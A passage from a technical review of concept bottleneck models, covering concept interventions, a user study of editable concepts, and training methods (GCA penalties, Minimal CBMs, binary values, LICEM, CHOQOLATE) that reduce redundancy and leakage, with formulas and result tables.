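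Ranjbar and colleagues describe the result as a trade-off, not a complete fairness solution. It shows that a small set of multipliers on the concept layer can change a model's behaviour without retraining the rest of the model. They compared only the same model with and without gates, so the result doesn't show whether multipliers on the unnamed hidden units of an ordinary classifier would work as well.

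Editing every concept unit can still fail if the information also reaches the output through other units. Sun and colleagues also built a text-generating version of CB-LLM, which has unnamed units alongside the concept layer. To steer it towards a class, they set that class's unit to 100 and all the other concept units to 0. On the 14 classes of DBpedia, a separate classifier assigned only 21% of the resulting texts to the intended class. The figure rose to 76% when training had removed concept information from the unnamed units.

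### Passing an edit on to related concepts

Learned gates suit a permanent change to a model, but a person correcting a single text needs something quicker. *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues, 2024) proposes updating the other concepts automatically when a person edits one. In the paper's example, a person tells the model that a yellow warbler is mainly yellow. This should also make a yellow crown more likely, but an ordinary CBM leaves the crown unit unchanged.

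A stochastic CBM predicts a joint normal distribution over the concepts' logits, with a mean μ for each concept and a covariance matrix Σ that records which concepts vary together. When a person changes the logit of concept *i* to η′*_i*, the expected logit of another concept *j* becomes

$$\bar\mu_j=\mu_j+\frac{\Sigma_{ji}}{\Sigma_{ii}}\,(\eta'_i-\mu_i)$$

If the two logits have equal variance, the fraction equals their correlation. Suppose that "overpriced" and "poor value" both have a probability of 0.9 (a logit of 2.2), and that their logits have a correlation of 0.9. A person lowers "overpriced" to a probability of 0.1 (a logit of −2.2). The same edit also corrects "poor value", whose logit falls by 0.9 × 4.4, to a probability of about 0.15.

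The size of an edit matters more here because the edit also changes related concepts. Under the percentile rule, marking a concept as present would lower its activation if it was already above the 95th percentile, and related concepts would also move the wrong way. The method instead chooses the logit that best fits the person's answer, moving it only in the right direction and keeping it within a 99% confidence region around the original prediction. The final layer then receives zeros and ones, which limits leakage.

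Vandenhirtz and colleagues tested the method on synthetic tables and images, not on text. They simulated a person who always gives the correct value, starting with the concept the model was least sure about, and averaged the results over ten training runs. Before any edits, the version that predicts a separate covariance matrix for each input was 69.9% accurate on the bird images, compared with 67.7% for a standard CBM with binary concepts. As concepts were corrected, its accuracy rose faster than the standard model's, and its advantage over the other methods was clearest after only a few corrections. The results were similar on small photographs whose concepts GPT-3 had written and an image model had labelled, so the method doesn't need people to label the concepts.

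Updating correlated concepts after an edit avoids the assumption that the other units can stay fixed, which helps at least when the model has made the same mistake about several concepts. But it also means that a person can't treat the units as separate controls. Suppose "slow service" has a probability of 0.6 and a correlation of 0.5 with "overpriced". The same edit to "overpriced" lowers the probability of "slow service" to about 0.14, even if the reviewer wrote that dinner took two hours. The person can set "slow service" back by hand, but only after noticing the change. A version of the method with one covariance matrix for the whole dataset makes these changes easier to anticipate, since anyone can look up which concepts an edit will move.

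Whether editing one concept should also change the concepts correlated with it depends on why they are correlated. An edit to "overpriced" should also change "poor value" because the two mean nearly the same thing. ACC, however, makes concepts correlated only because ChatGPT wrote them for the same class. For a review whose class was uncertain, a stochastic CBM trained on yes-or-no versions of ACC's scores would predict that the negative concepts were present or absent together. Correcting the price concept would therefore be close to choosing the class by hand.

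Later work keeps the same approach. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) assumes that correlated concepts may need several interventions. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) also passes edits to residual variables, which hold information missing from the concept list. Editing a named concept can therefore change evidence that the person cannot check by name.

### How people use editable concepts

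Unlike simulated people, real people don't correct every concept accurately. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two online studies. In one, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, another 342 people decided which of two sparrow species a photograph showed.

Each model had six concepts, three pointing to each class. For emails they included "time pressure", "problem alert" and "reply request", and for birds they included "striped chest" and "white throat". Every participant classified ten items and never learned which answers were right. The researchers chose the items so that the model was right on eight of the ten. They randomly assigned each person to work alone, to see the model's predicted class, to see the class and the detected concepts, or to see both and be able to edit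 the concepts.

| Support | Correct on emails | Correct on birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted class | 81% | 79% |
| Class and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Class and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

On emails, all three kinds of support improved accuracy over working alone, with no significant difference between them. But concepts did help people when the model was wrong. On those emails, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the class. On birds, only the groups that saw concepts did significantly better than people working alone, but neither differed significantly from the group that saw only the class.

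The ability to edit therefore added little on average, partly because about a third of the people who had it never used it. Excluding them raised the editing group's accuracy on birds to 86%, significantly above the 79% for the class alone (*p* = 0.049). This comparison is weaker than the randomised one because people who choose to edit may also look more carefully. Bogani and colleagues reply that excluding the same kind of participants made no difference on emails. That is a fair point, but looking carefully may help more when the evidence is a visible stripe.

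Editing also went better on birds. Participants were right on 88% of the photographs where they changed at least one concept and on 79% of those where they changed none. On emails the figures were 82% and 83%. People changed 33% of the wrong concept values and 5% of the right ones on birds, compared with 22% and 9% on emails. Given the average number of edits per person (9.6 on birds and 6.9 on emails), these rates imply that about four fifths of the bird edits fixed an error, while nearly two thirds of the email edits changed a value that already matched the dataset's label. This difference would explain why editing helped only on birds, though the calculation assumes that nobody changed the same value twice.

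Bogani and colleagues suggest that concepts work best when they are objective and easy to recognise, and when people are unsure of their own answer. Whether an email creates "time pressure" is partly a matter of opinion. Correlation between concepts could have added to the difficulty, because switching off "time pressure" leaves "problem alert" unchanged, but the study didn't test this.

Editing may also have reduced trust slightly. In both studies, people who used it agreed less that the system could outperform a novice than people who saw only the class. The overall trust score did not differ significantly between the groups.

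The researchers used only six concepts to avoid overloading the participants. CB-LLM's Yelp model has 248, and a person who wants to correct its price concept would have to find every other unit that responds to the same complaint.

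## Training methods that keep concepts apart, and their costs

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 restaurant reviews complain about slow service and 200 complain about rude staff, including 100 that complain about both. If one unit detects each complaint perfectly, with a value of 1 when the complaint is present and 0 otherwise, the two units have a correlation of 0.375. A training method that pushes this correlation to zero has to make at least one unit less accurate.

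If "rude staff" stays accurate, "slow service" can remove the correlation by subtracting 0.375 times the "rude staff" activation from its own.

| The review complains about | Accurate "slow service" unit | Decorrelated "slow service" unit |
|---|---|---|
| Slow service only | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 0.625 |
| Rude staff only | 0 | −0.375 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Removing a real correlation has caused leakage, because the decorrelated unit now depends on how the staff behaved as well as on service speed.

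But many correlations between units aren't real in this sense. Some come from ACC, and others from near-synonyms in the concept list. Ranjbar and colleagues argue that a layer meant for inspection shouldn't spread the same evidence over many correlated units. They treat low redundancy as a practical guide and don't claim that units should be independent. The objection to decorrelation is also weaker for their method, GCA, because its units have no concept labels for a penalty to conflict with.

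Where labels exist, a more defensible aim is for each unit to carry no information beyond its own concept. For yes-or-no concepts, two such units can be as correlated as their labels, but no more. Almudévar and colleagues use a measure called the oracle information score, which penalizes a correlation only if it exceeds the one between the labels. By this standard, a correlation of 0.375 between "slow service" and "rude staff" is acceptable, but 0.8 is too high.

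### Penalties on redundancy and spread-out activation

GCA learns its units from class labels alone, so several units can easily learn the same distinction. To discourage this, it adds penalties to the classification loss. With *a_ij* as the activation of unit *j* for text *i*, *B* as the number of texts in a training batch and *D* as the number of units, the three main penalties are

$$L_1=\frac{1}{BD}\sum_{i,j}|a_{ij}|$$

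$$L_{\text{excl}}=-\frac1B\sum_{i,j}p_{ij}\log p_{ij},\qquad p_{ij}=\frac{|a_{ij}|}{\sum_m|a_{im}|}$$

$$L_{\text{orth}}=\frac{1}{D(D-1)}\sum_{u\ne v}R_{uv}^2$$

*L*₁ makes activations smaller. *L*_excl measures how evenly a text's activation is spread over the units, and is lowest when one unit has all of it. Halving every activation halves *L*₁ but leaves *L*_excl unchanged. Of the three, only *L*_orth penalises redundancy directly, because it uses *R_uv*, the correlation between two units over the batch.

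Two weaker terms keep the gates closed on most tokens and make tokens with the same strongest unit behave alike. An optional term, usage diversity, discourages the model from using the same few units across texts. Ranjbar and colleagues used it for AG News but left it out for GoEmotions, where different emotions often share evidence.

They then retrained the GoEmotions model with individual penalties turned off. The figures are averages over five runs.

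| Training objective | Macro-F1 | Redundancy | Top-ten mass | Ablation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalties | 0.450 | 0.250 | 0.068 | 0.323 |
| Chosen penalties | 0.453 | 0.208 | 0.130 | 0.287 |
| Without *L*₁ | 0.455 | 0.228 | 0.076 | 0.324 |
| Without *L*_excl | 0.462 | 0.214 | 0.120 | 0.277 |
| Without *L*_orth | 0.455 | 0.220 | 0.130 | 0.286 |
| With usage diversity added | 0.442 | 0.202 | 0.162 | 0.295 |

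The penalties did not measurably reduce accuracy. Every F1 score is within about 0.01 of the score at the chosen setting, which is no more than the usual spread between runs. GCA scores well below an ordinary RoBERTa on this task, but mostly because its predictions pass through the concept modules. In the main experiment, the modules scored 0.451 without penalties and 0.459 with them, against RoBERTa's 0.523. F1 fell by an average of 0.124 for emotions with fewer than 100 test examples, but by 0.029 for the two most common labels.

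The benefits were modest too. For 672 units on the same scale, lowering redundancy from 0.250 to 0.208 raises the upper limit on the effective number of directions from about 16 to about 22.

*L*_orth contributed little, possibly because its weight is only 0.003. An average squared correlation can't exceed 1, so this term adds at most 0.003 to the loss, while *L*_excl can add up to 0.013. A much larger weight might separate the units further, but its drawbacks are unknown.

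The penalties seem to have helped more on AG News, where they more than halved redundancy without reducing accuracy. The penalty weights were also about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large there, and the objective included usage diversity.

### A penalty on extra information

Minimal Concept Bottleneck Models, which Almudévar and colleagues introduced alongside their argument that ordinary CBMs have no true bottleneck, try to remove leakage without forcing units to be uncorrelated. They penalise the information that unit *z_j* carries about the input *x* once the concept value *c_j* is known:

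$$I(Z_j;X\mid C_j)=\mathbb E\left[\log\frac{p(z_j\mid x)}{p(z_j\mid c_j)}\right]$$

The numerator describes the activation that the model gives to one input. The denominator describes the activations of all inputs with the same concept value, and is hard to compute. The method replaces the denominator with a simple distribution *q*(*z_j* | *c_j*). Substituting it gives

$$I(Z_j;X\mid C_j)=\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{KL}(p(z_j|x)\,\|\,q(z_j|c_j))\big]-\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{KL}(p(z_j|c_j)\,\|\,q(z_j|c_j))\big]$$

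The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative, so the first term alone is an upper limit on the extra information. Training can minimise that term instead.

The last step is to choose the distributions. Training adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the network's output *f_j*(*x*), which makes *p*(*z_j* | *x*) a normal distribution. The replacement *q* is a normal distribution with the same spread around a fixed target *t_j*, which is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The divergence between them is then half of a squared distance:

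$$\mathrm{KL}=\tfrac12\big(f_j(x)-t_j\big)^2$$

The full loss adds these squared distances, multiplied by a weight γ, to the usual class and concept errors. Suppose that, for reviews that complain of overpricing, an "overpriced" unit outputs 2 if the review is positive and 4 if it is negative. Both outputs clearly indicate that the concept is present, so an ordinary concept loss is low for both. The squared-distance penalty pulls both towards 3, which removes the difference that encoded the class. The added noise also makes much smaller differences unreliable for encoding the class.

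The fixed targets make interventions easier as well, because a person can enter 3 or −3 instead of relying on percentiles.

Almudévar and colleagues tested the method on images. In the table below, leakage is the percentage reduction in uncertainty about task-relevant properties missing from the concept list. "Weak" and "strong" are the lowest and highest values of γ they used for each dataset.

| Dataset | Leakage: ordinary CBM, weak, strong | Accuracy: ordinary CBM, weak, strong |
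|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (artificial scenes) | 28.1, 10.7, 0.0 | 99.9%, 92.7%, 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (artificial scenes) | 18.1, 2.5, 0.0 | 100%, 100%, 30.1% |
| CIFAR10 (small photographs) | 18.5, 18.0, 17.6 | 73.8%, 72.4%, 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8, 3.4, 2.4 | 77.6%, 78.3%, 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4, 1.0, 0.7 | 91.1%, 90.6%, 88.7% |

The strong penalty removed the leakage from the artificial scenes, and accuracy fell to roughly the level that binary concept values allow. Almudévar and colleagues argue that such a drop shouldn't count against the method, since the model no longer uses information from outside its concepts. That defence is fair for the artificial scenes but much weaker for CIFAR10, where the strong penalty lowered accuracy by 3.3 points and removed only about a twentieth of the leakage. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that leakage is hard to remove completely when the data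 varies a lot.

With the weak penalty on Shapes3D, leakage was only 2.5%, yet the model still classified every shape correctly. The concepts alone allow only about 30% accuracy, so the remaining leakage was enough to determine most predictions.

Concept accuracy hardly changed, falling from 96.3% to 95.8% on the birds even with the strong penalty. Interventions worked best overall on Minimal CBMs with weak or medium penalties, while correcting many concepts could raise the error of an ordinary CBM. The exception was AwA2, where all the methods responded about equally well and there was little leakage to begin with.

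Choosing γ is harder outside such experiments, because nobody has labels for the information missing from the concept list. The oracle information score could serve as a rough guide, since it can be computed from just the units and their concept labels, and its rank correlation with leakage ranged from 0.66 to 0.90 across the five datasets.

For text, the quality of the concept labels limits how well the method works. With yes-or-no labels, it would erase differences in how strongly texts express a concept. Graded labels avoid this because the target for a continuous concept is three times its score. But if the labels were CB-LLM's scores after ACC, the penalty would keep the class information in the units.

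### Binary values and a side path

An older remedy for leakage is the hard CBM that Havasi and colleagues proposed in 2022, which rounds each activation to a binary value *h_j*. A designer can also add a side path *r_k*(*x*), a direct connection from the text to class *k*, for information that the concepts leave out. The score for the class is then

$$o_k=b_k+\sum_j w_{kj}h_j+r_k(x)$$

Rounding limits the information that reaches the final layer but doesn't remove leakage from the unrounded activations. Almudévar and colleagues tested a binary model that predicts each concept partly from earlier ones. On Shapes3D, its leakage before rounding was 18.4%, about the same as the ordinary CBM's 18.1%. Explanations of such a model should therefore show the rounded values.

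When a model has no side path, the accuracy it loses depends on how much the concept list leaves out. The binary model was less accurate than the ordinary CBM by 1.2 points on AwA2, 2.1 on the bird dataset, 4.9 on CIFAR10 and 70.3 on Shapes3D.

A side path could recover some of this loss, but it can also carry information about named concepts, as the unnamed units did in the text-generating version of CB-LLM.

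Almudévar and colleagues suggest adding an unnamed unit to Minimal CBMs to carry the missing information, but leave this for future work. Mahinpei and colleagues had already found that such a unit doesn't reliably pick up the missing concept. The explanation should include the contribution of any side path around the named concepts. If the concepts add 0.5 to the score and the side path adds 2.5, a list of the top five concepts explains little of the score.

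### Weights that change from text to text

LICEM changes how the final layer combines the concepts. De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2024), in *Self-supervised Interpretable Concept-based Models for Text Classification*, replace the fixed weights with weights computed for each text:

$$o_k(x)=\beta_k(x)+\sum_j w_{kj}(x)\,c_j(x)$$

Each concept has a score *c_j* and a vector called a concept embedding. A small network computes the weights, between −1 and 1, from these embeddings. It subtracts the output of one subnetwork from that of another, which makes weights near zero more common. An explanation can therefore include only a few concepts, even if the whole model uses many.

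In one CEBaB review, the food was great but came so quickly that the guests felt rushed, and the place was too noisy. LICEM correctly classified the review as positive, but its explanation, "+1 Good Food", left out the service and the noise. A related model that produces logical rules listed good food, poor service and noise, but wrongly classified the review as negative.

The following table compares LICEM with a model without concepts and a CBM with fixed linear weights. In the last column, the language model Mixtral scores the concepts, without human concept labels.

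| Dataset | No concepts | Fixed weights | LICEM, human labels | LICEM, Mixtral's scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEBaB | 88.8% | 71.4% | 89.3% | 88.8% |
| MultiEmotions-IT | 75.7% | 42.7% | 73.3% | 83.5% |
| Drug reviews | 63.7% | 34.6% | 63.3% | 66.5% |

LICEM lost little or no accuracy, but its lead over fixed weights is probably smaller than it looks. The fixed-weight results had standard deviations of 7 to 10 points, which suggests that this baseline trained poorly. Boosted decision trees, which can combine concept scores in complicated ways, reached 83.0% on CEBaB, 69.0% on MultiEmotions-IT and 55.0% on drug reviews.

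Even these trees were 4 to 8 points behind LICEM with human labels. Part of the remaining gap may come from information in the concept embeddings that the scores don't contain. If two reviews both score 1 for "good food" and 0 for every other concept, LICEM can give "good food" a weight of +1 in one review and −1 in the other, and so predict opposite classes from identical scores. The class information then comes from the weights, and it can also come from the term *β_k*(*x*).

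De Santis and colleagues found that changing concepts affected LICEM's predictions more than those of ordinary CBMs. They had made random concept corrections during training to encourage this. The result shows that LICEM's predictions depend on the concept values, but not why a concept gets a particular weight in a particular text. They note that they haven't yet tested with users how easy the explanations are to use.

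### Merging correlated concepts

Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel (2026) built CHOQOLATE for image models that score concepts by embedding similarity, much as CB-LLM does for text before ACC. Its first layer combines the correlated concept scores into eight nodes instead of trying to separate them, and its second layer turns the nodes into classes.

Both layers use a Choquet integral, a weighted average that also allows inputs to interact in pairs. For scores *u_j* between 0 and 1, it is

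$$\mathcal C(u)=\sum_j a_ju_j+\sum_{j<l}\big[b_{jl}\min(u_j,u_l)+c_{jl}\max(u_j,u_l)\big]$$

The average uses weights that are at least zero and add up to 1. The minimum is high only if both concepts are present, while the maximum is high if either one is. If "overpriced" scores 0.9 and "poor value" scores 0.7, the minimum is 0.7, the maximum is 0.9, and the average is in that range, depending on the weights. The choice among the three matters most when someone edits one of the scores.

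| How the node combines them | Before the edit | After setting "overpriced" to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Minimum | 0.70 | 0 |
| Maximum | 0.90 | 0.70 |

A concept's share of a node, known as its Shapley value, is its own weight plus half of the weight of every pair it belongs to:

$$\mathrm{Shap}(j)=a_j+\tfrac12\sum_{l\ne j}(b_{jl}+c_{jl})$$

Shapley values summarize a node better than its separate weights do. The minimum and maximum of two scores add up to the sum of the scores, so different sets of weights can describe the same node, but they all give the same Shapley values. As with a linear final layer, though, the data can't determine how two concepts with identical scores share their weight.

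Training doesn't specify which concepts belong together. A softmax function makes the weights positive and makes them add up to 1, so a concept can gain weight only if others lose it. Training also changes small weights very slowly. On COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, the concept "train" quickly gained most of the weight in one node. Related concepts then gained weight while unrelated ones fell towards zero.

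The softmax seems to do more than the interactions between pairs to concentrate each node on a few concepts. Kazmierczak and colleagues measured this concentration with a Gini index, which is 0 if all concepts have equal shares and close to 1 if a single concept has nearly the entire share. On COCO, the index was 0.691 with the softmax alone, 0.694 with both the softmax and pairs, and 0.425 with pairs alone. Adding a penalty on the pair weights to the model with both raised it to 0.767.

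Among five methods with eight nodes each, CHOQOLATE was the most accurate on COCO (64.2%) and on a set of building styles (68.9%). It came second on cats, dogs and cars (95.1%) and on the birds (34.2%). The comparison doesn't show how much the eight-node limit reduces accuracy, but the reduction is probably large for 200 bird species. In a separate test, accuracy was 88.5% with 20 species and 54.6% with all 200, but the 54.6% doesn't match the 34.2% in the main comparison.

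The method also scales poorly to long concept lists, because the number of weights in each node is the square of the number of concepts. With CB-LLM's 248 Yelp concepts, each node would need 61,504 weights.

### Whether a group of concepts is still readable

Some of CHOQOLATE's nodes are easy to name, such as one that combined "ear", "muzzle" and "torso" and another that combined "bodywork", "license plate" and "engine". The nodes were far more concentrated than those of the other methods on all four datasets, but the correlation among the concepts in a node was clearly higher on only two. It was about the same on COCO and lower than the best competitor's on the building styles dataset. Neither concentration nor correlation measures whether people understand the nodes.

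For near-synonyms, a group can be a better explanation than a single name. A node that combines "overpriced", "poor value" and "excessive fees" shows that the model detected a price complaint, without implying that it can distinguish three kinds. Grouping also shows which concepts to edit together. Kazmierczak and colleagues tested such a group edit on bird photographs whose backgrounds misleadingly indicated the class. They removed all nine background concepts from a trained model and rescaled the remaining weights. Accuracy on the worst-affected group of photographs rose from 46.5% to 68.3%, though with a standard deviation of 10 points.

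Other groups are readable but not very informative. "Slow service" and "rude staff" could merge into "bad service", and a restaurant owner wouldn't know from that whether to hire more cooks or train the waiters. After ACC, the 54 sports concepts in CB-LLM's AG News model could merge into one node called "sports". The name might be accurate, but the explanation would only repeat the predicted class.

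CHOQOLATE's nodes also have no negative weights, so a concept can't count as evidence against something. "Tasty food" could raise the score for a positive review but not directly lower the score for a negative one.

None of these methods corrects wrong concept scores, so any misleading correlations in the targets remain. CT-CBM can avoid some duplication before training by choosing concepts from different co-occurrence groups.

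| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Tested on | Accuracy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCA's penalties | Redundant units and spread-out activation, with no consistent reduction in collective use | Text | None measurable from the penalties; about 6 points of macro-F1 on GoEmotions from the whole method |
| Minimal CBMs | Leakage | Images | 2 to 75 points with the strong penalty, most where the concept list omits essential information |
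| Binary values | Leakage into the final layer | Images | 1 to 76 points without a side path |
| LICEM | Long explanations that list many concepts, but not leakage | Text | At most about 2 points with human labels |
| CHOQOLATE | Correlated scores and collective use, by showing groups | Images | Unknown for the eight-node limit; from 2 points below to 11 above the best other eight-node method |
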